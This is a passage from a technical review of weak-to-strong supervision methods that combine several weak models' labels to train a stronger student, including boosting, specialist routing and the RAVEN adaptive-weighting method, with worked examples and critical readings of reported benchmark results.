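| Five supervisors, averaged loss | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five supervisors, evidential loss | 83.1% | 86.6% |

In the first column, five supervisors were no better than the best one, and the evidential loss was no better than a plain average. The evidential loss had an advantage only when the student also trained on its own guesses. The same was true on a harder reading task with three supervisors, where the evidential student scored 69.4% to FlyingSquid's 69.9% without this extra training, and 76.0% to 70.6% with it.

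FlyingSquid, which estimates the supervisors' accuracies from their votes, tied with equal weights. This is little evidence against learning weights, because the five supervisors were about equally accurate. Their accuracies give log-odds weights between 0.78 and 1.00, so any three supervisors outvote the other two. If their errors were independent, the best weighted vote would be the majority vote.

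But the weak models' errors were probably not independent. Cui and colleagues report that the models agreed on about 75% of items and take this as a sign that they make different mistakes. If supervisors with these accuracies made errors independently and were equally accurate on both classes, they would agree on only about 59%. The extra agreement suggests that the models share many mistakes, so their five labels provide less information than five independent labels would.

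For text generation, the weights were unequal. The task was to extract details such as a time or a place from commands to a home assistant, and the score was a version of F1 that gives partial credit. Cui and colleagues say that they set the weights according to the weak models' performance, but the weights don't follow the models' own scores:

| Supervisor | Its own F1 | PGR of a student trained on it alone | Preset weight |
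|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 66.5 | 37% | 0.3 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 65.1 | 34% | 0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.0 | 17% | 0.2 |
| GPT2-Large | 66.0 | 15% | 0.1 |
| TinyLlama | 67.6 | −25% | 0.1 |

BLOOM had the lowest score but tied for the highest weight, while TinyLlama had the second-highest score but tied for the lowest weight. The weights follow the order of the PGRs instead. Choosing weights by PGR may be sensible, since the goal is a good student, but it requires correct labels.

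The choice of weights also mattered little. The student scored 72.1 with these weights and 71.5 with equal ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. It scored only 68.7 when each supervisor was weighted by its confidence on each item. The form of the labels made a much larger difference, and the student scored 65.6 when it trained on the supervisors' answers without probabilities.

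TinyLlama's results show that a model's reliability depends on what it has to do, which a single weight for the whole model would not capture. In another method, all the supervisors proposed answers and then scored the whole pool to pick a single training target. The student reached 67.1 when TinyLlama both proposed and scored answers, and 70.6 when TinyLlama only proposed them and the other four supervisors did the scoring.

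### A specialist for each item

Liu and Alahi argue that voting and averaging work when most supervisors are right, but not when only one or two are. Training a separate network to send each item to the right supervisor normally requires correct labels, so they use the student to choose the supervisor instead.

The supervisors form a hierarchy. On ImageNet, a generalist covers all 1,000 classes, and below it are levels with two, four and eight specialists, which cover 500, 250 and 125 classes each. Training proceeds as follows:

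1. The student first trains on the generalist's labels.
2. For each item, the method treats the student's current answer as correct and picks the specialist that gives this answer the highest probability. If there is information about which specialist's area the item belongs to, the method multiplies this in as well.
3. The student trains on the labels from the chosen specialists. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat at the next level of specialization.

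This resembles the expectation-maximization algorithm in the Dawid–Skene model, with the student's answer in place of the estimated label. The chosen specialist can disagree with the student, so the student isn't simply trained on its own answers. Suppose the student calls a basset hound a beagle, and one specialist covers all dogs. The dog specialist is still chosen, and it may supply the right breed.

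On ImageNet, each class belongs to one specialist per level, so the student's guess mostly determines which group's specialist is chosen. Each specialist's weight of 1 or 0 reflects the subject of the photograph more than the quality of the specialist. If the guess falls in the wrong group, the chosen specialist has never trained on the correct class and is very unlikely to name it.

A filter removes some of these mistakes. The method trains a separate local student for each specialist and keeps an item only if the local student's prediction roughly matches both the specialist's label and the main student's prediction. In the experiments, a rough match meant agreement within the top three classes.

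To test the assignment step, Liu and Alahi compared it with an oracle that always picks the right specialist. With the oracle, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than five percentage points. With the student's choices, the increase was about two thirds as large. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, where six specialists each covered a style of image, such as sketches or paintings, the improvement was 17% with single-class labels and 14% with soft labels.

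Of the four methods, this one comes closest to learning which supervisor to trust, because it chooses between specialists without needing correct labels. But it requires specialists whose areas together cover the whole task, and a student that is already good enough to tell those areas apart. A student that is confidently wrong will tend to pick the supervisor that makes the same mistake, and the filter will then keep the wrong label because the models agree.

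### Boosting with correct labels

AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, maintains a weight for every training example as well as for every model:

1. All examples start with equal weights that sum to 1.
2. A weak model trains on the weighted examples. Its error ε is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. The model receives a voting weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each wrong example by e^α and of each right one by e^(−α), then rescales them to sum to 1. The next model trains on the new weights.

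The voting weight is half the log-odds weight from the first section, and halving every weight doesn't change the outcome of a vote. But AdaBoost measures the error on the reweighted examples, which requires knowing which answers are wrong.

Suppose the first model has an error of 0.2. Its α is 0.69, so the weights of the examples it got wrong double and the weights of the rest halve. The misclassified fifth of the examples now has half of the total weight. The weight splits evenly like this whatever the error is, so the model just trained always scores exactly 50% on the new weights, and the next one has to learn something different.

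EnsemW2S adapts this to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token of every answer its own weight. AdaBoost's formula gives a negative weight to any model that is wrong more than half the time, which is common when there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. The usual correction for c classes adds ln(c − 1) to the log-odds. With 50,000 tokens, that adds 10.8 to every model's weight, and models with errors of 0.6 and 0.3 end up with nearly equal weights of 10.4 and 11.7. Agrawal and colleagues instead compare each model with the pretrained model it started from, whose error is ε_pre:

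αₜ = ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ) − ln((1 − ε_pre)/ε_pre)

If the pretrained model's error is 0.7, the same two models get weights of 0.44 and 1.69. A model's weight is positive whenever training has reduced the error, and boosting stops when a new model doesn't reduce it. After each round, the method multiplies the weight of every token the model got wrong by e^αₜ, then rescales all the token weights to sum to 1. To label a new question, it multiplies each model's next-token probabilities by that model's α, adds the results, samples a token, and repeats until the answer is complete.

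The 2024 version reports gains of up to 14% over a single supervisor. With plain AdaBoost on the science question task, the average gain was 6.5% when supervisors and students had similar questions, and 3% when the supervisors trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones. These figures are probably too high, because Agrawal and colleagues ran up to ten rounds and plotted the round that produced the best student.

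Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in a rewritten *EnsemW2S*, choose the number of models on a separate validation set, with a maximum of five. The supervisors are copies of Qwen2.5-3B and the student is Qwen2.5-7B, which also trains on the supervisors' correctly labelled questions. These are the accuracies when all the questions come from the same source:

| | Science exams (ARC) | Cause and effect (QuaRTz) | Mathematics (Math-MC) |
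|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | 54.0% | 81.3% | 61.7% |
| Five supervisors, equal weights | 52.8% | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| EnsemW2S supervisors | 57.0% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| Student of the single supervisor | 56.7% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Student of the EnsemW2S supervisors | 58.7% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| Student with correct labels | 59.4% | 88.8% | 65.9% |

The students of the boosted supervisors came within one percentage point of the ceiling. When the supervisors trained on easy questions and the test used hard ones, the gains were smaller, from 45.4% to 46.7% on ARC (ceiling 51.2%) and from 83.3% to 85.7% on QuaRTz (ceiling 87.5%).

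The second row suggests that the weights matter, but the method in that row always combines five models, while EnsemW2S can stop earlier, so some of EnsemW2S's advantage may come from leaving out bad models. In experiments with Pythia, an older family of models, the weight reported for an ensemble is usually within 5% of the weight for a single model, so the members probably counted almost equally. In one of those experiments, the ensemble's labels were slightly less accurate than the single supervisor's (51.5% against 52.9%), but the student trained on them was slightly better (55.4% against 54.5%).

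### When boosting fails

Sang and colleagues tried boosting on the same science question task, with GPT2-small as the supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students. Besides AdaBoost, they tested *gradient boosting*, in which each new model trains to reduce the error that remains in the combination so far. Both methods used three rounds:

| Supervision | Weak supervisors | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
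|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| AdaBoost | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 69.5% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 67.9% |

AdaBoost barely changed the labels and made all three students slightly worse. Gradient boosting improved the labels by one point, but only one student benefited.

AdaBoost's first model was 68.5% accurate, the second 63.8% and the third 52%, which is close to guessing. Sang and colleagues found that the second and third models' loss barely fell during training. Reweighting had concentrated their training on hard examples that were unrepresentative of the task, so the models failed to learn the general pattern. With gradient boosting, accuracy declined more slowly from model to model, but the fifth was only 54.2% accurate.

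Weighting AdaBoost's three models by the log-odds of their accuracies would give weights of 0.78, 0.57 and 0.08. The first model would outweigh the other two combined, so the vote would always match that model's answer. AdaBoost computes its weights from training errors instead, but this result is consistent with the gain of only 0.1 points. Boosting needs later models that are weak but still useful, and most of the models it produced here would have no effect under a good weighting rule.

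A simpler method, *bagging*, did better. Each model trains on its own random sample of the data, and their votes count equally. Seventeen copies of GPT2-small reached 68.9%, compared with 66.1% for one. The medium and large students improved by 1.9 and 1.2 points, but the XL student did not improve. The size of the gain is uncertain because the single model's score was 2.4 points lower here than in the boosting experiments.

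It isn't clear why Agrawal and colleagues had more success with AdaBoost on the same task and largely the same family of models. Some of the difference arises because they chose the best round, while Sang and colleagues always used three rounds. The results also overlap, since Agrawal and colleagues found that better supervisors did not produce better students when very small supervisors labelled hard questions for the largest students.

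### The missing piece

Equal weights suited the classification experiments by Cui and colleagues, where the supervisors were similarly accurate, but equal weights are a worse choice on unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 weak models that differed only in their random starting points and found that the models' accuracies varied much more under distribution shift than on familiar data. However, they also found that the evidential method usually did worse than equal weights under these shifts.

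Boosting does weight supervisors by their reliability, but it measures that reliability on the labelled examples used to train them. Those weights may be inaccurate when the student needs labels for harder or unfamiliar questions, and updating them requires the correct labels that are missing. None of the four methods used unlabelled items alone to learn an overall weight for each supervisor on the new data.

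## How can the weights be learned while the student trains?

Jeon and colleagues fill this gap with RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), which gives a supervisor more weight when its labels fit the student's current predictions. The student then trains on labels combined with the updated weights. This is circular, so the outcome depends on where the student starts and how far training moves the weights.

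### The training procedure

In the image experiments, the student is a large pretrained vision model whose internal parameters stay frozen. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and training adjusts only a linear classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of those features. The features never change, so they only have to be computed once, and a training run took at most an hour on a single graphics card.

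The supervisors are frozen too, after training on correctly labelled data from another source. Their accuracies on familiar data were within about two points of each other, so testing them on such data would hardly help in choosing between them.

RAVEN adds one trainable weight per supervisor. Write qᵢ(x) for supervisor i's soft label on item x and s(x) for the student's class probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between the student and the weighted label:

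L = CE(s(x), w₁q₁(x) + … + wₙqₙ(x)), with w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

This is the familiar loss for an average of soft labels, except that training can now change the weights as well as the student. It proceeds as follows:

1. Find the "easy" items, on which all the supervisors give the same class the highest probability.
2. Train the student's classifier on the easy items only, with every weight fixed at 1/n. This warm-up lasts for 10%, 20% or 50% of the training steps.
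3. Switch to all the items. For each small batch, combine the soft labels with the current weights, and take one gradient step on the classifier and one on the weights to reduce the loss.
4. Raise any weight below one millionth to one millionth, then divide all the weights by their sum. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training ends.

Jeon and colleagues use the loss on a validation set to choose the length of the warm-up and the two learning rates, which set the size of the steps.

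### Why the weights start out fixed

Training can lower the loss either by moving the student toward the combined label or by changing the weights so that the combined label moves toward the student. The second is a shortcut that requires no learning about the task, and it is most harmful at the start, when the student's classifier is still poor.

Suppose an item belongs to class B, but the untrained student gives class A a probability of 0.6. One supervisor gives B a probability of 0.9, and another gives A a probability of 0.9. Their cross-entropies with the student are 0.88 and 0.55, so weight shifts toward the second supervisor, which is wrong. The student then trains on a combined label that favors A more strongly, so at the next step it agrees even more with the wrong supervisor.

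A similar problem is well known in *pseudo-labelling*, in which a network labels new items and then trains on those labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how the network becomes more confident in its own mistakes and harder to correct. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, 4,000 of them correctly labelled, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which discourages overconfidence, reduced this to 7.2%. Arazo and colleagues also begin with a warm-up, but theirs uses correct labels.

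RAVEN has no correct labels to warm up on, so it starts the student on items where all the supervisors agree. For three independent supervisors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on two balanced classes, all three agree on 39% of items. Their shared answer is right on 97% of those, while majority vote is right on 83% of all items. The student therefore starts with fewer but more accurate labels, provided the supervisors don't make the same mistakes.

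Fixing the weights during the warm-up fully blocks the shortcut. By the time the weights can change, the student should be making predictions that reflect the task rather than its own random initialization.

### What the weights respond to

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so with the student held fixed we can split the loss into one term per supervisor:

L = w₁C₁ + … + wₙCₙ

Here Cᵢ is the cost of supervisor i, its average cross-entropy with the student:

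Cᵢ = average over items of −Σₖ qᵢ(x)[k] ln s(x)[k]

The sum runs over the classes k. The formula gives a high value when the supervisor puts probability on classes to which the student assigns low probability. It doesn't use the correct labels.

The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is Cᵢ. For example, if three supervisors have equal weights and costs of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 subtracts 0.040, 0.055 and 0.060 from the weights, leaving 0.2933, 0.2783 and 0.2733. Dividing by their sum, 0.845, gives 0.3471, 0.3294 and 0.3235. The first weight ends up higher than it began because it shrank the least before the division.

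If we hold the student fixed and repeat the step, the differences grow:

| Steps | Cost 0.40 | Cost 0.55 | Cost 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.329 | 0.323 |
| 5 | 0.433 | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 0.239 | 0.097 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

After 16 steps, the first supervisor has all the weight except for the two millionths that the floor reserves for the others. If its cost were only slightly lower than theirs, it would still end up with nearly all the weight, but this would take more steps. Nothing in this loop favors a mixture, because a weighted average of fixed costs is smallest when the lowest cost gets all the weight.

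A method that always picks the best supervisor can still produce worse labels than equal weights. In the earlier group with accuracies of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, for example, majority vote is more accurate than the best supervisor.

How far the weights move depends largely on the learning rate. With the costs above and a learning rate of 0.001, the largest that Jeon and colleagues tried, the process would take about 1,700 steps. With the smallest, 0.000001, it would take about 1.7 million, and the weights would barely move in an ordinary training run. The same costs can therefore produce final weights of 0.34 or 1.00. The order of the weights gives some information about the costs, but their size is a poor measure of each supervisor's reliability.

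The normalization in step 4 also favors supervisors that already have a lot of weight. As long as no weight has reached the floor, a weight rises only if it is larger than that supervisor's share of the summed costs. Suppose two supervisors have costs of 0.4 and 0.6, and the first one's weight has fallen to 0.3. Its share of the costs is 0.4, so an update with a step size of 0.1 lowers its weight to 0.289, even though it has the lower cost.

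This can't happen to the supervisor with the lowest loss if training starts from equal weights and the losses stay the same. But the losses change as the student improves, so a supervisor whose weight fell early may not regain it after becoming the best fit. That is another reason to train the student reasonably well before letting the weights change.

### Confidence also counts

Two supervisors can choose the same class and still have very different costs. Suppose the student gives class A a probability of 0.9, one supervisor gives it 0.99 and another gives it 0.80:

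−0.99 ln 0.9 − 0.01 ln 0.1 = 0.127

−0.80 ln 0.9 − 0.20 ln 0.1 = 0.545

The less confident supervisor costs more than four times as much, although both agree with the student. It isn't even further from the student's probabilities. We can split any cost into two parts:

Cᵢ = (supervisor i's entropy) + (its divergence from the student)

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the supervisor's own label is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the supervisor's and student's probabilities are identical. The confident supervisor has an entropy of 0.056 and a divergence of 0.071, while the second has an entropy of 0.500 and a divergence of 0.044. The second supervisor is closer to the student, but its much higher entropy gives it a larger total. Even a supervisor that matched the student exactly, at 0.90, would have a total of 0.325, compared with 0.127 for the confident one.

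Confidence can therefore outweigh agreement. Suppose there are two classes and the student always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.9. One supervisor agrees with the student on 85% of items and always gives its own choice 0.99. Another agrees on 95% of items but gives its choice only 0.80. Their average losses are 0.450 and 0.611, so the weight goes to the first, even though it disagrees with the student three times as often. This is reasonable if the first supervisor's confidence is justified, but an overconfident supervisor would get the same advantage.

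Training the student and the weights together makes this more serious. For any set of weights, a student flexible enough to fit any labels would do best by copying the combined label exactly, and the remaining loss would be that label's entropy. That entropy is never lower than the weighted average of the supervisors' own entropies, so the lowest possible loss would come from giving all the weight to the most confident supervisor, regardless of its accuracy.

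RAVEN's student is much less flexible, which is a safeguard. A linear classifier on frozen features can't copy errors that follow no pattern in those features, so trusting a supervisor that makes such errors still raises the training loss. Errors that follow a learnable pattern don't raise the loss in this way. For example, if a supervisor labels every photograph with snow as the same animal and the features represent snow well, the student can learn that mistake.

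### An earlier system with a different loss

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski had already trained source weights and a classifier together in *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021). Their sources are mostly hand-written rules, and a small neural network weights each source separately on each item, using the item's features and the sources' votes.

One of their tests, which involved classifying people's biographies, shows how the features can help. One source was always right, and up to 2,000 others were copies of a single random voter. Label models that rely on agreement failed because the copies agreed perfectly. The jointly trained classifier did as well as one trained on correct labels, plausibly because no classifier can predict random votes from a biography.

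To update the weights, Rühling Cachay and colleagues use a loss that treats the student's prediction as a fixed target and moves the combined label toward it. In RAVEN's loss, the combined label is the target, so changing the weights changes the target.

If we use their direction on the example with 0.99 and 0.80, the loss is lowest when the combined label equals the student's 0.9, which requires weights of about 0.53 and 0.47. RAVEN's loss is instead lowest at weights of 1 and 0.

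Rühling Cachay and colleagues found that their system became brittle and much less accurate when the targets could move. This doesn't show that RAVEN has the same problem, because their system learns a separate weight for every item, which leaves far more room for bad solutions. But even with fixed targets, their system could reach degenerate solutions if it trained too long. They recommend using a small set of correct labels to decide when to stop early. Without one, they use a setting that keeps the combined label from depending on a single source. RAVEN's only limit on how much it can rely on one source is the floor of one millionth on each weight.

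### Mixing logits for text

For text classification, RAVEN averages *logits* instead of probabilities. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to 1. The combined label is therefore

softmax(w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)

where zᵢ is supervisor i's list of logits and softmax is the conversion just described.

Forecasting researchers call this *logarithmic pooling*. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which one forecaster gives the first of two outcomes a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 25%, while averaging the logits gives about 3%. A confident forecast counts for much more when logits are averaged, which is sensible if the forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Checking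 calibration on unfamiliar data requires correct labels.

The loss is no longer a weighted sum of separate costs. With two classes, let y be the combined label's probability for class A. Write ℓᵢ for supervisor i's log-odds in favor of A and ℓₛ for the student's. Each item then pushes wᵢ upward in proportion to

y(1 − y) × ℓᵢ × ℓₛ

The push is positive when the supervisor and the student predict the same class and negative when they don't, and it grows with the supervisor's confidence. The factor y(1 − y) is close to 0 when the combined label is nearly certain, so most of the influence comes from items whose combined label is uncertain.

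In the earlier example, the supervisors giving A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 have log-odds of 4.60 and 1.39, so each step adds 3.3 times as much to the first supervisor's weight before the weights are divided by their sum. With probabilities, each step subtracts a positive amount from each weight, and dividing by the sum widens the gaps between the weights. With logits, each step instead adds a positive amount for every supervisor that mostly agrees with the student, and dividing by the sum pulls the weights toward each supervisor's share of the total added. On this single item, with the student fixed, they would settle at about 0.77 and 0.23. The text version is therefore less prone to give one supervisor all the weight, although both versions favor confident agreement with the student.

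### Preference pairs

In preference training, the student is a language model that learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. The supervisors are *reward models*, which give each response a score. The standard *Bradley–Terry model* turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability σ(r₁ − r₂) that the first response is better, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

Jeon and colleagues start from direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Let a be the change in the log-probability of the chosen response compared with a frozen copy of the student from before this training, and let b be the change for the rejected response. The DPO loss for one pair is

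−ln σ(βa − βb)

with a single preset β. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

Here the supervisors only decide which response counts as chosen. Their weights don't appear in the loss, so it has no gradient that could update them. Jeon and colleagues' version, DPO-R, replaces β with two numbers that depend on the weights:

−ln σ(β_c a − β_r b)

The combined score of a response is the weighted sum of the supervisors' scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the combined scores give the probability β_c that the chosen response is better, and β_r = 1 − β_c.

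When the supervisors are undecided overall, both numbers are 0.5. The loss is then ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, which still trains the student to prefer one of the two responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies β by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the chosen response is better, so a tie has no effect on the student. It also describes conservative DPO, which trains the student toward even odds on a tie.

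When the supervisors are confident, DPO-R mostly raises the probability of the chosen response. At β_c = 0.95, the rejected response has only about a twentieth of the influence. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of shrinking the rejected term this way. Under ordinary DPO, the probabilities of both responses often fall. Shrinking the rejected term generally kept the chosen response more probable, but it also reduced the gap between the two. Yang and colleagues advise shrinking it only slightly.

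In DPO-R, the we-weight updates unexpectedly depend on whether the student has raised or lowered the two responses' log-probabilities in total, not on which response it prefers. Since β_r = 1 − β_c, the expression inside σ equals β_c(a + b) − b, so raising β_c lowers the loss only if the total change, a + b, is positive.

In DPO-R, a higher weight does not reliably show that a supervisor agrees with the student. Suppose the student agrees with the supervisors' choice, having raised the chosen response's log-probability by 1 and lowered the rejected one's by 3. With β_c = 0.8, the expression inside σ is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. With β_c = 0.6, it is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, which gives a lower loss. The gradient therefore pushes down hardest on the weights of the supervisors that favor the chosen response most strongly. If the student had instead raised the chosen response by 3 and lowered the rejected one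 by 1, those weights would rise. The first case is realistic because DPO often lowers both probabilities.

### Why the best supervisor might win

For the version that mixes probabilities, Jeon and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that the most accurate supervisor should get the highest weight. They make two assumptions:

- The supervisors' combined prediction usually names the same class as the best supervisor, which is also more confident than the combination.
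- Each supervisor puts nearly all of its probability on one class.

At first the weights are equal, so the student learns to imitate the supervisors' average. The average resembles the best supervisor, so the student does too. By the second assumption, a supervisor's loss depends almost entirely on the probability the student assigns to the class that supervisor chose. The best supervisor's choices match the student's most often, so it has the lowest loss and gains weight. The student then moves closer to it, and the cycle repeats.

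We can check this with the three independent supervisors whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If they are fully confident and the student reproduces their average vote on every item, their losses are 0.351, 0.379 and 0.434, so the more accurate supervisors have lower losses. The losses differ much less than the accuracies do, but repeated steps would still give all the weight to the first supervisor.

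The conclusion depends on the first assumption, that the group already resembles its best member, which is most of what the argument needs to prove. Without this assumption, the argument shows only that the supervisor closest to the group's average gets the most weight. Nothing in the cost function makes that supervisor the most accurate. If the two weaker supervisors made the same mistakes, the average would be closer to them than to the best one.

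The second assumption mainly simplifies the cost. Jeon and colleagues note that only the best supervisor has to satisfy it, because its confidence then lowers its own cost. This works only if the best supervisor is also among the most confident, since unjustified confidence would lower a worse supervisor's cost in the same way.

A different argument relies on weak-to-strong generalization and doesn't require the group to resemble its best member. Suppose that in a two-class task, the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every item after the warm-up, and each supervisor gives its own choice 0.99. The losses for supervisors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 would be 0.34, 0.77 and 0.99, even if the two weaker ones always made the same mistakes. How well the weights identify the best supervisor would then depend on how much of the task the student has learned by the time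 the weights start to change.

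## Does adaptive weighting find the most accurate supervisor?

Jeon and colleagues report that by the end of training, RAVEN gives its highest weight to the most accurate supervisor "in most cases", but they don't say how often. They support this with plots of the weights and with the finding that RAVEN's students outperform those trained with equal weights. The students' performance is only indirect evidence, because RAVEN also includes a warm-up, which could help the students even if the weights were useless.

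### Unfamiliar images

The main tests use three image collections from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that face data unlike their training data. iWildCam contains photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node tissue that may include a tumor, and FMoW contains satellite images. The supervisors were copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random seeds. They learned from correctly labelled images, and the student then trained on their labels for images from other cameras, another hospital or another period. These are the accuracies on further images from the new source, with PGR in parentheses:

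| | Average supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of three, equal weights | Student of three, RAVEN | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% (4.2%) | 49.4% (9.7%) | 52.8% (16.3%) | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% (2.5%) | 72.2% (17.1%) | 73.7% (22.0%) | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% (−1.3%) | 27.5% (4.3%) | 29.5% (10.1%) | 59.7% |
| Average | 45.6% | 46.8% (1.8%) | 49.7% (10.4%) | 52.0% (16.1%) | 84.1% |

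Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement in PGR over equal weights, from 10.39% to 16.09%. They report that accuracy rose from 49.70% to 51.54%, although RAVEN's three scores average 51.97%, the figure in their later tables. Either way, the gain is about two percentage points, and the student remains more than 30 points below one trained on correct labels.

Each score is an average of ten runs, but the runs share supervisors. Run 1 used supervisors 1 to 3, run 2 used supervisors 2 to 4, and so on, so the ten runs needed only 12 supervisors. Even if we treat the runs as independent, the gain of 1.5 points on Camelyon17 is about the size of its standard error, 1.4 points. The evidence is better on iWildCam (a gain of 3.4 with a standard error of 1.6) and FMoW (1.9 with 1.1). Both methods used the same supervisors in each run, so the run-by-run differences would be more informative,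 but the published tables give only averages and standard deviations.

The absolute scores are low partly because the supervisors are deliberately weak. In *WILDS*, an ordinary classifier trained on the same three hospitals scored 84.9% on the fourth, well above RAVEN's student, but *WILDS* used correct labels from the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training.

Two details make the iWildCam scores harder to interpret. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, so *WILDS* mainly uses a score that counts every species equally, while Jeon and colleagues report accuracy, which rare species hardly affect. The cameras also take photographs in bursts. *WILDS* keeps each burst together when it separates training from test data, but Jeon and colleagues divided their images at random. If they divided individual photographs rather than whole bursts, the student trained on near-copies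 of the test images. That would help explain why it reached 94.8% when trained with correct labels, while in *WILDS* a classifier tested on photographs from cameras it had trained on reached only 75.7%.

### Familiar and corrupted images

Adaptive weighting matters less without distribution shift. On ImageNet, where the supervisors were almost equally accurate, RAVEN's student scored 67.90% and the equal-weights student 67.11%. Burns and colleagues' method, which uses a single supervisor and trains the student partly on its own confident predictions, did slightly better than RAVEN, at 68.26% (a PGR of 68.1%, compared with RAVEN's 66.3%). With seven supervisors, RAVEN reached 68.35%, compared with 68.60% for Liu and Alahi's specialists.

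ImageNet-C distorts the same photographs in 19 ways, such as blur, noise and artificial frost. These are some of the results, with a smaller student than in the other image tests:

| Distortion | Average supervisor | Student of one supervisor | RAVEN student | Student with correct labels | RAVEN's PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated color | 44.3% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 60.1% | 31.2% |
| Brightness | 40.6% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 58.9% | 27.6% |
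| Elastic distortion | 38.0% | 37.8% | 38.8% | 52.9% | 5.1% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 42.9% | 0.1% |
| Frost | 10.5% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 36.9% | −1.4% |
| Glass blur | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 31.8% | −5.8% |

RAVEN's PGR was positive for 17 of the 19 distortions, but below 1% for eight of those. For the other two, frost and glass blur, the student did worse than its supervisors. When every supervisor is wrong about 90% of the time, choosing the best of them can't help much. This test compares RAVEN with a single supervisor, not with equal weights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the learned weights.

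### Text and preferences

The text experiments cover the sentiment of Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, and American medical exam questions (MedQA) labelled by supervisors that had learned from Indian ones. Every group had three supervisors:

| Task and models | Average supervisor | Equal weights | Best other method | RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Llama 1B to 8B | 68.2% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% (PGR 75%) | 72.2% |
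| Amazon, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | 66.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 70.2% (PGR 86%) | 70.8% |
| Amazon, Qwen 0.5B to 14B | 66.3% | 70.5% | 71.0% | 71.3% (PGR 54%) | 75.7% |
| MedQA, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 25.7% | 26.3% | 26.5% (PGR 43%) | 27.6% |
| MedQA, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% (PGR 19%) | 36.4% |

The first two rows are the best results for RAVEN as a whole. In both, its students beat the equal-weights students by about 2.5 points, while scores varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs. On reviews without a shift, the advantage was 0.1 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Jeon and colleagues note that the shifted tests had more training examples, so the two sets of PGRs are not directly comparable. They report no text experiment that separates the effect of the weights from that of the warm-up, and they plot the weights only for the image tasks.

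The medical results are too close to chance to support any conclusion. MedQA comes in versions with four and five answer options, so random guessing would score 25% or 20%. Even on the full test set of 1,273 questions, an accuracy near 25% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the 7B student's gain over its supervisors.

The ceilings are also surprisingly low. In *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), which introduced both students, fine-tuning on MedQA's correct labels brought the 7B model to 52.0% and the 70B model to 65.4% on the four-option version. With three worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on exam questions, the 7B model scored 37.4%. In the RAVEN experiment, it scored only 27.6% after training on correct labels, which suggests that the training drew out little of what the model knew. Much higher scores are possible on this task, as current models reach about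 95% in *From Small to Large* (2026).

In the preference experiments, GPT-4o compared each student's responses with reference responses, and the student's score is the share of comparisons it won. In one test, supervisors trained to judge which answers people find helpful then judged which were harmless. In another, supervisors trained to judge summaries then judged which chat responses sounded human.

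| | Supervisor | Equal weights | RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful to harmless | 59.8% | 62.7% | 64.0% (PGR 59%) | 67.0% |
| Summaries to human-like chat | 57.5% | 68.1% | 70.4% (PGR 50%) | 83.0% |
| Harmless to harmless (no shift) | 59.8% | 61.4% | 63.6% (PGR 53%) | 67.0% |

The harmlessness test used 1,000 examples, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, slightly more than RAVEN's 1.3-point lead over equal weights in the first row. GPT-4o's choices also aren't ground truth.

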